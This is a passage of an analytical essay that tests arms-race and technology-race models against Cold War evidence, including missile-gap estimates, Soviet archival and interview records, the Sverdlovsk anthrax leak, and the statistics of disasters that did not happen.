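| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 | About 250 |

The missile gap actually favoured the United States, which had about 40 ICBMs in 1961. The usual figure of four Soviet ICBMs comes from the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at RAND. He attributes it to an estimate of June 1961, but the agencies sharply reduced their joint estimate only in September. Four may have been close to the truth, but the agencies gave the president a range of 10 to 25 launchers. They chose the lower end to allow for the possibility that the Soviet Union could fire only a token salvo from a few launchers.

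The 1960 forecasts rested on very little evidence. In the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* for that year, analysts admitted that they could not positively identify a single operational launching site and had no direct evidence of the production rate. In June 1961 the CIA (1961) explained that bomber estimates depended mainly on good information about production and units, while missile estimates relied much more on indirect evidence and on ideas about Soviet military thinking. British analysts estimated Soviet ICBMs more accurately from much the same raw intelligence, so assumptions probably contributed a good deal to the American error.

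Bird and Bird explain in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the analysts had to prove a negative. One photograph of a launch site could show that missiles existed, but only photographs of every plausible site could rule out hundreds more. President Eisenhower had stopped spy flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because he hoped to negotiate arms control. In August 1960 the first fully successful American spy satellite brought back more usable photographs than all 24 flights combined. By the summer of 1961, satellite coverage and reports from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, had largely settled the matter.

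The Soviet Union was still in the race, despite having few ICBMs. The analysts of September 1961 also counted 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe. They thought Soviet leaders had deployed few of the first ICBMs because the missile was too cumbersome, and were pressing ahead with a smaller one, so the Soviet Union had probably skipped a generation of long-range missiles. Ellsberg instead took the small ICBM force as a sign of more limited aims, because he thought leaders bent on world conquest would have built a large one while they had the chance.

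The two explanations imply different levels of enmity. If the Soviets fielded few of these missiles because they were bad weapons, the small number doesn't show how much Soviet leaders wanted to win. To tell which explanation is right, a historian would need Soviet minutes from around 1958 in which leaders discussed a larger force and gave reasons for rejecting it, since American photographs couldn't show why the force was small.

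In October 1961 the deputy secretary of defence, Roswell Gilpatric, said in a speech that the United States knew it was ahead. The speech exposed the Soviet bluff and made the two countries' capabilities close to public. Emery-Xu and colleagues' formulas predict that after such a change, a competitor that is far behind will become more careful if enmity is moderate and less careful if it is very high. Nine days after the speech, the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb ever tested, and the following year it sent medium-range missiles to Cuba.

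The test can't have been a response to the speech, because Khrushchev had announced it several days before Gilpatric spoke. The missiles in Cuba are a better candidate for a response, since they could quickly make up for a shortage of ICBMs. They would fit the prediction for bitter rivals, but they risked war rather than a failure of the technology, and Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba.

### Forecasts that were too low

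The missile gap encouraged a version of the action-reaction theory of arms races, which holds that each side arms mainly in response to the other. In this version, American planners overestimate Soviet forces and build more weapons to be safe, the Soviet Union responds, and the cycle repeats. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009) reprints a 1976 essay in which the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter tested whether American planners had overestimated Soviet forces.

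Wohlstetter collected the long-term forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers that US defence secretaries gave to Congress between 1962 and 1972. He chose them because they were official, influenced budgets, and gave numbers and dates specific enough to be proved wrong. He compared each forecast with what American intelligence later observed. Across 51 forecasts, the top of the range reached the actual number only nine times, the middle exceeded it only twice, and the bottom never exceeded it.

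If each forecast had been equally likely to miss in either direction, a result this lopsided would occur less than once in a trillion tries. But the same department was forecasting the same forces year after year, so one mistaken belief about Soviet aims could have produced most of the errors. In March 1963, for example, analysts wrote in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) that they saw no sign that the Soviets were trying even to match American numbers. Wohlstetter thought the forecasters had overcorrected after the embarrassment of the missile gap and had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders shared the American idea that a few hundred missiles aimed at cities would be enough.

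He concluded that the popular theory of the arms race was false. The United States had underestimated Soviet forces, and its spending on strategic weapons had fallen from $32.6 billion in the 1952 budget to $7.7 billion in 1976, both in 1976 dollars. The total explosive power of those weapons had peaked at about two and a half times its 1972 level. He argued that even an overestimate need not cause a race, because a threat that looks large enough can make responding seem pointless. A laggard in the race models may give up for the same reason.

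The arms control specialists Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone replied that Wohlstetter was attacking a straw man, since no serious analyst believed that the United States invariably overestimated. Wohlstetter answered with quotations, including Stone's statement that the Defense Department "invariably exaggerates the Soviet threat". He added that he had tested the milder claim that planners tended to overestimate, and the forecasts contradicted that too.

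Michael Nacht, another critic, compared the forecast totals with the actual totals and found that the forecasts had improved. Wohlstetter showed that this measure was misleading because the totals included missiles that forecasters could already see. If a rival adds 100 missiles every year and a forecaster always predicts 10, the forecaster expects a total of 10 in the first year, and the rival has 100. In the tenth year the forecaster can already see 900 and expects 910, and the rival reaches 1,000. The forecast has risen from 10 percent of the true total to 91 percent, although it is still 90 missiles too low. When Wohlstetter counted only missile silos that the Soviet Union had not yet begun to build at the time of each forecast, the forecasts averaged about a third of the actual number and grew worse over time.

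Wohlstetter clearly wins this exchange, but his conclusion goes further than his evidence. The forecasts he studied begin just after the missile gap, so they leave out the most famous overestimate. He recognised that error but argued that the United States had underestimated Soviet medium-range missiles by about as much at the same time. More importantly, he tested American beliefs and had no Soviet records. The American ICBM force grew from about 40 missiles in 1961 to more than 1,000 later in the decade, and much of the Soviet build-up he describes came after that growth began. Even without American overreaction, Soviet leaders may well have been reacting to the American build-up.

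His evidence on spending is also only indirectly relevant to risky technology races, because a country can cut its budget and still rush a new weapon into service, or spend more to make its weapons safer.

### Soviet files on the build-up of the 1970s

Some of the missing Soviet records surfaced after the Cold War in the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee from 1974 to 1990. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) used them to examine the fear of many American experts in the late 1970s that the Soviet Union's new multiple-warhead missiles could soon destroy about 90 percent of American ICBMs in a surprise attack.

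This depended on accuracy, which analysts express as the radius of a circle around the target within which half of the warheads would land. American analysts estimated a radius of 220 to 280 metres for the improved missiles that the Soviet Union began testing in 1977. Test results in Kataev's papers show about 400 metres, and Soviet planners assumed 350 to 400. The missiles also flew a shorter distance in the tests than they would have in a real attack, so they might have been less accurate in war.

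The difference may sound small, but its effect is large. If a warhead destroys any silo within 300 metres and misses follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance that one warhead succeeds is

1 − 0.5^((300 / radius)²).

If a warhead must land within 300 metres of a missile silo to destroy it, and half of all warheads land within 250 metres of their target, the chance of destroying the silo is 63 percent with one warhead and 86 percent with two. If half land within 400 metres, the chances are 32 and 54 percent. The 300 metres is only an example, but Podvig's calculation with the recorded accuracies and yields gives a similarly large correction. He finds that in 1991 the Soviet Union had barely reached the ability that American analysts had attributed to it ten years earlier.

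American analysts also overestimated how well Soviet silos could withstand an attack. They estimated the silos' resistance at 5,000 pounds per square inch or more. In Kataev's records, the strongest silos could withstand 1,500, and about 40 percent could withstand no more than 150.

Together, Wohlstetter's and Podvig's findings suggest that the direction of American errors depended partly on what satellites could show. Analysts could count finished silos, and Podvig agrees that they knew the size of the Soviet force well, but they had to guess what the Soviet Union would build next and how good its missiles were. In the 1960s they underestimated future numbers, and in the 1970s they overestimated quality. In the early 1980s they overestimated future numbers too, predicting about 10,000 ICBM warheads by 1988, although Soviet plans called for no more than 6,500. Historians therefore can't correct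 the estimates by subtracting a constant bias.

Podvig concludes that Soviet planners mainly wanted a force that could retaliate after an American attack, and that internal inertia set the pace more than American actions did. He points out that they abandoned a guided warhead that would have greatly improved accuracy, a strange choice for a country planning to strike first. His conclusion counts against a strict action-reaction theory but not a looser one, since planners who worry about surviving an American attack are responding to American weapons in general. Kataev's papers are better evidence about missiles than about the leadership's aims, because he was one official and kept what passed through his hands.

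### Accidents and the records that are missing

None of these files contains much about accidents, the evidence most needed to test the race models. The Soviet germ-weapons programme shows how long a government can hide an accident. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and both countries signed a treaty banning them in 1972, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme. Soviet leaders apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too. If so, this was another case of a country racing a rival that had already stopped.

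In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the secret police seized the hospital records, but two pathologists hid tissue samples and notes. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had been responsible. The American biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues then traced the victims' locations on one day in April and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

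Meselson's work established where the anthrax came from, but a historian of races also needs to know why it escaped. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the programme, wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and that the next shift started the machinery without replacing it. He wasn't there and was repeating what he had heard. Even if he was right, the cause could have been pressure to outproduce the Americans or an ordinary failure to pass on a message. Shift logs and production orders might show which, but the military has not released them. The Americans corrected their count of Soviet missiles within about four years of the first alarm, and historians got test results for Soviet missile accuracy after about thirty years. More than forty-five years after the Sverdlovsk leak, they still have no official account of what went wrong.

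The gaps in the record are systematic. Governments have the most reason to hide the accidents that reflect worst on them, and a government that is breaking a treaty has to hide the whole programme. American files are also much fuller than Soviet ones, and Chinese files are largely closed. A historian who counted recorded accidents would therefore tend to conclude that open countries were more careless than secretive ones.

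Secrecy creates a further difficulty because it hides accidents and is also one of the conditions in the models. Suppose that four in ten secret programmes have a serious accident, compared with two in ten open ones. If historians learn of every accident in the open programmes but only a quarter of those in the secret ones, they will count two accidents in ten open programmes and one in ten secret ones, and conclude that secrecy halves the risk when it actually doubles it. Adding more cases won't correct this error if historians keep missing the same share of accidents in secret programmes.

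American files are also incomplete. The government still withholds passages of the September 1961 missile estimate, mostly about how it obtained its information. Aftergood (2014), in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, reports the release of a page from the Manhattan Project's internal history seventy years after officials wrote it. The officials wrote that they believed they had stopped spies from passing on any substantial amount of information, but Soviet agents had been sending out details of the bomb.

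### Using dated beliefs as a test

In 1944 Soviet leaders knew a good deal about the American bomb, while American officials knew little about Soviet work and thought their own secret was safe. The race models usually leave out this asymmetry, treating capabilities as either public or private for both sides. A historian should therefore record separately what each side knew about the other and what it thought the other knew about it. Archives are well suited to this, because an intelligence estimate is good evidence of what analysts told their government on a particular date, even when it is wrong about the rival.

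The most promising evidence comes from moments when a government suddenly changed its estimate of a rival's strength, though the rival's capabilities had hardly changed that month. In November 1944 and September 1961, the Americans discovered that a rival was much weaker than they had feared. In August 1949, they discovered that a rival was stronger than they had thought when the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb almost four years earlier than American experts had expected, as Houghton reports. If a close rival makes the leader in a race less careful, American precautions should have increased after the discoveries of 1944 and 1961 and decreased after the one in 1949.

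A steady improvement or decline in safety practice couldn't produce that pattern, but other events might. A world war was under way in 1944, the Korean War began within a year of the Soviet test, and the missile estimate came during a crisis over Berlin. The historian would do best to focus on the first few months after each discovery and on officials who had read the new intelligence. The safety records would have to come from the American side, where they are most likely to survive. They might include requests to waive a test or postpone a deadline, if someone kept the refusals as well as the approvals.

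## Studies of who made the decisions

If a historian found those safety records and they showed that American precautions hardly changed after the discoveries of 1944, 1949 and 1961, that would count against the race models. It might have happened because officials didn't care how close the rival was, or because some of them cared a great deal but failed to change what the laboratories and armed services were doing. The models cannot represent the second explanation, because they treat each competitor as a single decision-maker that learns about its rival and then sets its own level of safety.

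### Routine and bargaining

The political scientist Graham Allison proposed two alternatives in a 1969 article and a 1971 book, *Essence of Decision*, about the Cuban missile crisis. In the first, a government is a collection of organisations that mostly follow established procedures. Leaders can choose among the procedures but can't easily invent new ones. In the second, policy comes from bargaining among officials who see a problem differently, partly because they hold different offices, and the result may be something none of them wanted.

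In 1962 American spy planes photographed missile sites in Cuba that Soviet crews had not camouflaged. Allison attributed this to organisational routine, since the crews built the sites as they did at home, where they had nobody to hide them from. Anyone who treats the Soviet Union as a single decision-maker has to explain instead why it wanted the Americans to see the missiles. Allison also argued that President Kennedy's choice of a naval blockade came out of bargaining among his advisers, several of whom had at first favoured an air strike.

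Applied to a race, the explanations lead to different expectations about a government that discovers its rival is weaker than it had feared.

| Explanation | What sets the level of care | What should follow the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Unitary actor | The gap, enmity and decisiveness | More care, fairly soon |
| Organisational routine | Existing procedures | Little change until the procedures next come up for revision |
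| Bargaining | The relative strength of officials | More or less care, depending on whom the news helps |

In *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992), Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond found many flaws in the logic of Allison's book. Allison's unitary actor paid too little attention to how its opponent would respond, which made the model weaker than the game theory of the time. Evidence against Allison's model is therefore not necessarily evidence against a race model, in which each side anticipates the other.

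Bendor and Hammond also denied that simple routines make behaviour rigid. Simple rules can combine to produce flexible behaviour, as they do in a chess program, and an organisation may well have a routine for reacting to a rival, such as an annual intelligence estimate that shapes the next year's orders. They called the bargaining explanation an "analytical kitchen sink" because Allison had included so many influences in it. They also argued that it neglected hierarchy, because a president can dismiss the other bargainers and so is not their equal.

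Under the explanation in the last row of the table, news of a weak rival can lead to more care or less, so the explanation rules nothing out until someone specifies who was bargaining, what they wanted and how much power each of them had. Finding this out takes unusual access to the people or their files, which two studies of the nuclear competition had.

### The Pentagon's own history

In 1974 James Schlesinger, the US secretary of defence, commissioned a history of the arms competition with the Soviet Union because he thought ignorance of the recent past was hampering debate about nuclear policy. The historian Ernest May and two specialists in security policy, John Steinbruner and Thomas Wolfe, completed the *History of the Strategic Arms Competition, 1945–1972* in March 1981. It is more than a thousand pages long, and the Pentagon classified it top secret. A censored version came out in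 1990.

Wampler (2009) published extracts in a tribute to May, with a commentary by the historian William Burr. According to Burr, the three wanted to know whether decisions about nuclear forces followed any consistent pattern, and how far each side was imitating the other, defending itself or acting on its own initiative. They could use secret files from the armed services, civilian agencies and the CIA, and they commissioned chronologies, supporting studies and interviews with former officials. For Soviet decisions they had to rely in part on American intelligence reports.

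Because of this imbalance, the history is much better evidence about Washington than about Moscow. Its American chapters describe rivalries between the services in detail, while its account of Stalin's policy relies on inference from much less evidence. This difference in the records might be the only reason that American policy looks like the result of bargaining and Soviet policy looks like the result of planning.

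The history's main conclusion is that neither country developed its strategic forces "only in direct immediate reaction" to the other. May, Steinbruner and Wolfe instead found "complex patterns of mutual influence", and they rejected every sweeping generalisation they had considered, including action-reaction cycles, an inexorable Soviet design and the momentum of science. This modest finding refutes the claim that reaction explains everything, which few people have defended, but the history doesn't estimate how much reaction explains.

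The authors also thought that much of what Americans wrote about the Soviet threat in the early years came from fear of what the Soviets might do rather than evidence of what they were doing. They acknowledged that the American build-up of 1950–53 was meant not only for defence but also to help create a suitable world order. Burr criticises them for giving little weight to Stalin's own worries about security.

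### What former Soviet officials said

The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which compares American forces with those of rivals, paid for a second study, in which researchers could question people from the Soviet side directly. From about 1990, the defence contractor BDM interviewed retired Soviet officers, weapons scientists, factory managers and Communist Party officials. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) contains the records of interviews with 22 Soviet and seven American witnesses. About a third of the pages of testimony come from General Andrian Danilevich, who had spent 26 years on the General Staff, the military's central planning body.

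*Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995), a doctoral thesis based on the same interviews, describes how they were conducted. John Hines, a former US Army officer and government analyst, tried to ask every witness the same questions and to see each one alone. Many were afraid to be alone with a foreigner, and some took several years to trust him. He tried and failed to get into the relevant archives for the years after 1960, so he could rarely check a memory against a document. He counted his surprise at some of the answers as a form of validation, though a surprising answer shows only that the witness wasn't repeating what Hines already thought.

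The witnesses largely agreed on the danger of nuclear war. In *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, Burr and Savranskaya (2009) retell Danilevich's story of a 1972 exercise. Officers told Soviet leaders that an American attack would kill 80 million citizens and destroy 85 percent of the country's industrial capacity. When the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had to press a button, he trembled and asked his defence minister, "this is definitely an exercise?" A 1968 Defence Ministry study had found that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. Yet nearly all the witnesses said they had believed the United States was preparing a first strike.

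If the retired officers were right, Soviet leaders feared a shared catastrophe and built more weapons anyway, as race models describe. But the officers had reason to present Soviet policy as frightened and defensive, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They also contradicted one another on matters they could be expected to know about. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the General Staff, dismissed a defector's account of a Soviet alarm about nuclear attack in the early 1980s as self-serving falsification. General Gelii Batenin, who had worked for Akhromeev, told Hines and colleagues that he knew the alarm well and could recall no tenser time since 1962. Akhromeev was still advising the Soviet president when he spoke, while Batenin spoke in Virginia in 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

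The witnesses also disagreed about a safety decision. Soviet designers had considered a system that would launch missiles automatically if sensors detected the light, shock or radiation of a nuclear attack. Danilevich said the military had judged it too dangerous and stopped work on it. Several others said the military had deployed it but would have switched it on only in a crisis. This disagreement matters more for testing the race models than the general agreement about fear, because the decision concerned how much accident risk the Soviet Union would accept.

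### The "internal arms race"

Hines's most important finding is that, according to the witnesses, Soviet industry usually prevailed over the military in deciding how many weapons to build. American analysts had assumed that the military decided what it needed and that industry supplied it. Industry dominated the Military-Industrial Commission, the state body that coordinated weapons production, and a department of the party's Central Committee. Brezhnev was indecisive even before his health failed in the mid-1970s, and after that he barely governed. In 1976 Dmitrii Ustinov, who had spent his career running the arms industry, became defence minister.

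Kataev, the party's adviser on the defence industry, described the competition between missile design bureaus as a kind of internal arms race. At a meeting near Yalta in July 1969, Vladimir Chelomei's bureau presented a missile with six warheads, and Mikhail Iangel's presented one with four that would better survive an attack. The defence minister, Marshal Andrei Grechko, backed Chelomei, and Ustinov, then the party secretary for defence industry, backed Iangel. Brezhnev asked for a compromise, and the Soviet Union built both missiles. Grechko was so unhappy with the accompanying plan for more survivable forces that he left his country house by the back door to avoid signing it.

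General Nikolai Kravets recalled that the Soviet Union at one time fielded up to 12 types of intercontinental missile. Another official proposed cutting the number to two or three, but Ustinov refused because he feared unemployment. Kataev described a factory director who asked Ustinov to take a few dozen more missiles. Ustinov wondered what he would do with them, but took them after the director replied, "how will we feed the workers?" Kataev also said that the navy had at times stockpiled four to eight full loads of some submarine missiles, when one and a half would have been enough.

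Hines concludes that internal pressures mainly determined how many weapons the Soviet Union built, while competition with the United States mainly determined their quality. Soviet designers followed the Americans in developing multiple warheads, more accurate missiles and cruise missiles. They also built a space shuttle, over the Defence Ministry's objections, because they wrongly believed the American one was a military system.

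If Hines is right, part of the Soviet arsenal existed because nobody would close a production line, which would explain an error in American intelligence. Analysts who thought of the Soviet Union as a single decision-maker saw a dozen types of missile and looked for the war plan that required them. Some concluded that Soviet leaders were preparing to fight and win a nuclear war.

His division between quantity and quality is probably too neat. Grechko wanted more missiles for military reasons, so for much of the build-up the defence minister and industry both favoured larger numbers. Danilevich said that the Soviet Union sought superiority in missile numbers because it believed the Americans were trying to keep their lead, which makes quantity a reaction too. Many of the witnesses who blamed industry were officers who had lost arguments with it. Kataev's testimony is more persuasive because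 he worked on industry's side, and it agrees with Podvig's account of Soviet inertia. But Podvig drew on Kataev's own papers, and Kataev helped Hines to arrange interviews and to understand how decisions were made, so these sources are not independent.

Officials could also use a foreign threat to argue for programmes at home. Sergei Blagovolin, an economist, told Hines and colleagues that around 1971 he had worked on a study which estimated that the United States, once mobilised, could build 50 nuclear submarines and 50,000 tanks a year. He said that officials used this estimate in the 1970s and 1980s to justify Soviet programmes. An order for tanks that cited the estimate could therefore have used the American threat only as a pretext.

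Andrew Marshall, who directed the Office of Net Assessment and was one of the seven American witnesses, was not fully satisfied with the study he had sponsored. He noted in September 1995 that Hines had left BDM before finishing it. Burr and Savranskaya infer from his memo that he didn't accept the argument about industry's role in setting force levels, but they don't report his reasons. He was not defending the view of the Soviet state as a unitary actor, since he and his colleague Joseph Loftus had long before explained Soviet spending on air defence and shorter-range nuclear forces partly by the memory of the German invasion and the influence of particular military services, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024). Marshall may therefore have agreed that organisations mattered and doubted only that industrial organisations mattered most.

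### Two readings of the same record

Both studies are cited in a dispute about current American policy. *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021) argues against the view that American weapons programmes provoke rivals to build and that American restraint would lead them to hold back. It was published by the National Institute for Public Policy, a research organisation that favours modernising US nuclear forces. It cites the conclusion of May, Steinbruner and Wolfe, the BDM finding about quantity, and interviews with more than a dozen former senior American officials. It also quotes the former defence secretary Harold Brown, who said of the Soviets in 1979, "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build".

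They make a good case against the idea that American restraint leads to Soviet restraint. Brown's remark is hard to reconcile with that idea, although it doesn't show why the Soviets kept building. The Soviets would have kept building during an American pause if their factories needed orders, but also if their government was determined to catch up.

Trachtenberg and colleagues accept that the two countries influenced each other, and some of their examples show one reacting to the other. Richard Perle, a former Pentagon official, told them that when the United States froze its Minuteman missile force at 1,000 silos, the Soviet Union could design its own force for a known number of targets. They also credit new American missiles in Europe with bringing about the treaty that eliminated Soviet ones. Soviet leaders responded to American actions in both examples, so, like Podvig's findings, these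 examples count only against a strict action-reaction theory. The conclusion they borrow from the 1981 history also rejects the idea of an inexorable Soviet design, which counts against replacing the action-reaction theory with that idea.

Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, had defended a more limited version of action-reaction several years earlier. His *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014) traces the phrase to a September 1967 speech by Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, who said that a build-up by either side necessarily triggers reactions by the other. Krepon thinks these reactions were especially strong when missile defences and multiple warheads were maturing in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and again when new intermediate-range missiles appeared about a decade later, but he doesn't claim that they always happened.

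This fits the BDM evidence on quality fairly well. The United States put multiple warheads on its land-based missiles in 1970 and on its submarines in 1971, and the Soviet Union did the same in 1974 and 1979. A slower competitor working on the same technology could produce the same sequence without reacting, but the Soviet witnesses said they were following the Americans. Krepon's version would be easier to test if he had said beforehand which weapons should provoke a reaction. As it stands, if a weapon provoked none, that could be explained by placing it in a quieter period.

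McNamara's speech is hard to explain if the US government is treated as a unitary actor. He warned that new weapons fuel an arms race and, in the same speech, announced a limited missile defence, supposedly against China. Krepon cites a 1972 essay by Morton Halperin, who had worked in McNamara's Pentagon, that explains the decision by bureaucratic and domestic politics. McNamara opposed a large system, while military chiefs and senators wanted one, and a small system let President Johnson avoid a break with either side. Soviet analysts would have been baffled by the speech if they read it as one person's reasoning.

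Domestic politics also affected what governments said about slowing down. In *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), the historian James Cameron examines the Reagan administration's use of "strategic stability", a term from the theory of arms control for a balance in which neither side gains by striking first or by building more. The administration didn't use the term when it proposed new arms talks in November 1981. By the following spring, a popular movement for a nuclear freeze was growing, and Secretary of State Alexander Haig told Reagan that he needed a dramatic proposal to reverse its momentum. Reagan's speech in May 1982 made stability a central aim.

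The same language helped to save the MX, an accurate new missile with up to twelve warheads. In December 1982 the House of Representatives cut the money for producing it. A presidential commission then presented 100 MX missiles, a smaller mobile missile and arms reductions as a single package that would increase stability. Enough members of Congress accepted a reduced version of the package, in exchange for what Cameron calls mostly cosmetic changes to the American negotiating position. In another essay, Cameron recounts that Thomas Schelling, who helped develop the idea of stability, complained in 1985 that arms control had "gone off the tracks".

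The American offer of restraint changed because of voters and Congress, while the gap between the two countries stayed almost the same, so a historian can't use a public offer of restraint to measure how much a government feared disaster. But Cameron also finds that behind the public offers, the Reagan and Bush administrations consistently tried to limit Soviet strengths and protect American ones. To Moscow, the United States may have looked much like a single competitor, despite all the bargaining in Washington.

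### Acting as if with one mind

Modellers can reply that a state might act as if it had one set of goals, however its officials reached their decisions. The economist Milton Friedman made a similar argument in 1953, when he wrote that an expert billiard player can be described as if he calculated the angles, even though he does not.

Economists often argue that competition drives out firms that don't maximise profits. That argument is weak for great powers, because there are few of them and they seldom disappear. The Soviet Union, for example, spent many years building missiles it didn't need.

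A better defence of treating a government as a single actor starts from bargaining. Suppose two factions share power equally in the laggard's government, one with an enmity of 0.9 and the other with an enmity of 0.3. If the laggard loses to a safe leader, each faction gets 1 minus its own enmity. A compromise that weights the two payoffs equally is then exactly what a single actor with an enmity of 0.6 would choose. The split into factions therefore doesn't affect the leader's safety, which in the simplest race model with a gap of 0.3 is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5.

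Factions start to matter when power shifts between them. If the more hostile faction gets three-quarters of the weight, the laggard's enmity rises to 0.75 and the leader's safety falls to 0.4. The chance of disaster rises from 50 to 60 percent, although neither country's capability has changed and nobody has changed their mind. The model can describe the race before and after the shift, but it can't predict the shift, and a historian who missed it would look to the rival country for the cause.

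The defence fails altogether when officials want something that the model leaves out. Soviet weapons policy may have come closer to one man's choices once Ustinov headed the Defence Ministry. But no level of enmity can represent a wish to keep a factory open, because the factory needs the order whoever wins the race. On some questions, officials may have had no settled preference. Hines asked Kataev, who had worked closely with the small group that controlled defence policy, how the group would have responded to three American nuclear strikes on remote military targets. Official policy promised massive retaliation, but after a long pause Kataev said he didn't know.

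### The contest among bureaus

If internal rivalry had fully determined how many missiles the Soviets built, the number would not have depended on how far behind, how hostile or how open the Americans were. Predictions about the gap, enmity and openness would then fail for quantity, though they might hold for quality, where the Soviets watched the Americans closely.

The models make predictions about safety, but most of the testimony is about output. The dispute at Yalta comes nearest to a choice about safety. A government whose missiles can survive an attack has less reason to launch them at the first alarm, which may be false. Grechko opposed spending on survivability because it would leave less for additional missiles, which is a real trade-off between safety and performance. But according to *Negotiating Primacy*, the Soviet Union began to strengthen its silos because researchers feared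 the new American warheads. In this case, a greater threat from the rival led to more protection, perhaps because missiles that can survive are also better weapons. The race models would not predict this because they assume that safety always reduces performance.

A contest model might fit the design bureaus better than it fits the two states. In a standard version by the economist Gordon Tullock, each competitor's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If n equal bureaus compete for orders worth V, each spends V × (n − 1)/n² trying to win. If V is 100, two bureaus spend 25 each, and each has an expected net gain of 25. If a third joins, the expected net gain falls to about 11.

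Brezhnev's habit of approving every design changes the result. Suppose the bureaus share 80 of the 100 equally whatever happens and compete only for the other 20. With two bureaus, each spends only 5 and expects to gain 45, and with three, each can still expect to gain 29. Guaranteed orders give bureaus less reason to compete hard but much more reason to enter, so one would expect many similar missiles and little pressure to improve them, which is roughly what the witnesses described.

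The comparison is imperfect because personal connections decided some of these contests, and a bureau that lost an order did not face a disaster. But the bureaus did share one harm, since each new production line added to the burden on the Soviet economy. That is closer to Gan's model, in which every company adds to a common hazard, than to one in which only the winner can cause a disaster.

The bureaus are useful to historians because several of them competed repeatedly, and at any given date they all faced the same United States. American behaviour alone therefore can't explain why one bureau took more risks than another. Kravets recalled that a mobile missile from Iangel's bureau exploded during a test in 1968, and that the government cancelled the programme. Chelomei's bureau had begun work on a shorter-range mobile missile in 1964. If the bureaus' test records become available, a historian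 could check whether Iangel's engineers skipped steps because they feared that Chelomei would finish first, and whether they were more careful on projects where no other bureau was competing.

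## Catastrophes that did not happen

No technology race has yet ended in a disaster that ruined every competitor. Neither the explosion of Iangel's mobile missile nor the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk hurt the United States. How strongly this record suggests that races are safer than the models predict depends on how many races there were, and on whether anyone would have survived a sufficiently severe disaster to notice it.

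### What safe endings can rule out

Suppose historians agree that there have been five independent races and that all five ended safely. If every race carried the same risk of disaster, the chance that all five would end safely was (1 − risk)^5.

| Risk per race | Chance that all five end safely |
|---|---|
| 1% | 95% |
| 10% | 59% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 45% | 5% |
| 67% | 0.4% |

A record of five safe races is only 1.6 times as likely at a risk of 1 percent per race as at 10 percent. A historian who initially thought these two risks equally likely should then give the lower one a 62 percent chance. If the risk were above about 45 percent, five safe races would occur less than 5 percent of the time, so 45 percent is the 95 percent upper bound on the risk per race. The record is therefore evidence against very high risks, such as the 67 percent in one version of the simplest race model, but it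 barely helps distinguish moderate risks from low ones. It would take 32 safe races to make the record twenty times as likely at 1 percent as at 10 percent.

Five real races would be weaker evidence than five independent ones. If they involved the same rivals in the same decades, they may all have ended safely for the same reason. In the extreme case they count as a single race, and the likelihood ratio between a 1 percent and a 10 percent risk of catastrophe per race falls to 1.1. Competitors may also have stayed out of the races they thought most dangerous, and governments concealed some accidents, so the record probably makes races look safer than they are.

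A record without disasters is especially unhelpful for testing comparative predictions. Suppose a model puts the risk at 30 percent in each of three close races and at 5 percent in each of two lopsided ones. The chance that all five end safely would be 31 percent. If closeness made no difference and every race carried the average risk of 20 percent, that chance would be 33 percent. Historians could not tell from five safe outcomes whether closeness mattered.

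The nuclear record provides more data if one counts years instead of races. In *How Dangerous?*, Gavin (2020) argues against nuclear alarmism, pointing out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon since August 1945, despite many crises and even wars involving nuclear-armed states. This is strong evidence against a very high risk. If the chance of nuclear war were 10 percent a year, the chance of 80 years without one would be about 2 in 10,000. But one could accept everything Gavin says about the past and still be alarmed, because a risk of 1 percent a year would mean a 45 percent chance of 80 years without nuclear war and a 63 percent chance of at least one within a century.

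### The anthropic shadow

These calculations assume that historians would have been around to record a disaster. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that estimates based on the past will be too low for catastrophes that could have left no observers. The paper is mainly about natural hazards, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcano eruptions.

In their simplest model, a catastrophe happens in a given period of the past with probability P, and if it happens, humanity survives with probability Q. By Bayes' rule, the chance that survivors have a catastrophe in their past is

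PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If the chance of an eruption is P = 0.5 and the chance that life survives one is Q = 0.1, then of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have no eruption. The other 500 would have one, and life would survive on only 50 of those. So 50 of the 550 planets with survivors, or one in eleven, would have an eruption in their past, although the true chance of an eruption was one in two. Ćirković and colleagues call the ratio of the true chance to the frequency among surviving planets the overconfidence parameter. Here it is 5.5, and it grows without limit as Q approaches zero. They conclude that we should have no confidence in past frequencies of an event that would certainly have wiped out humanity.

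Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, had already presented this model and attributed the effect to an asymmetry between past and future. A huge catastrophe may well happen in the future, but nobody can expect to find traces of one in the past, because no one would have survived to find them.

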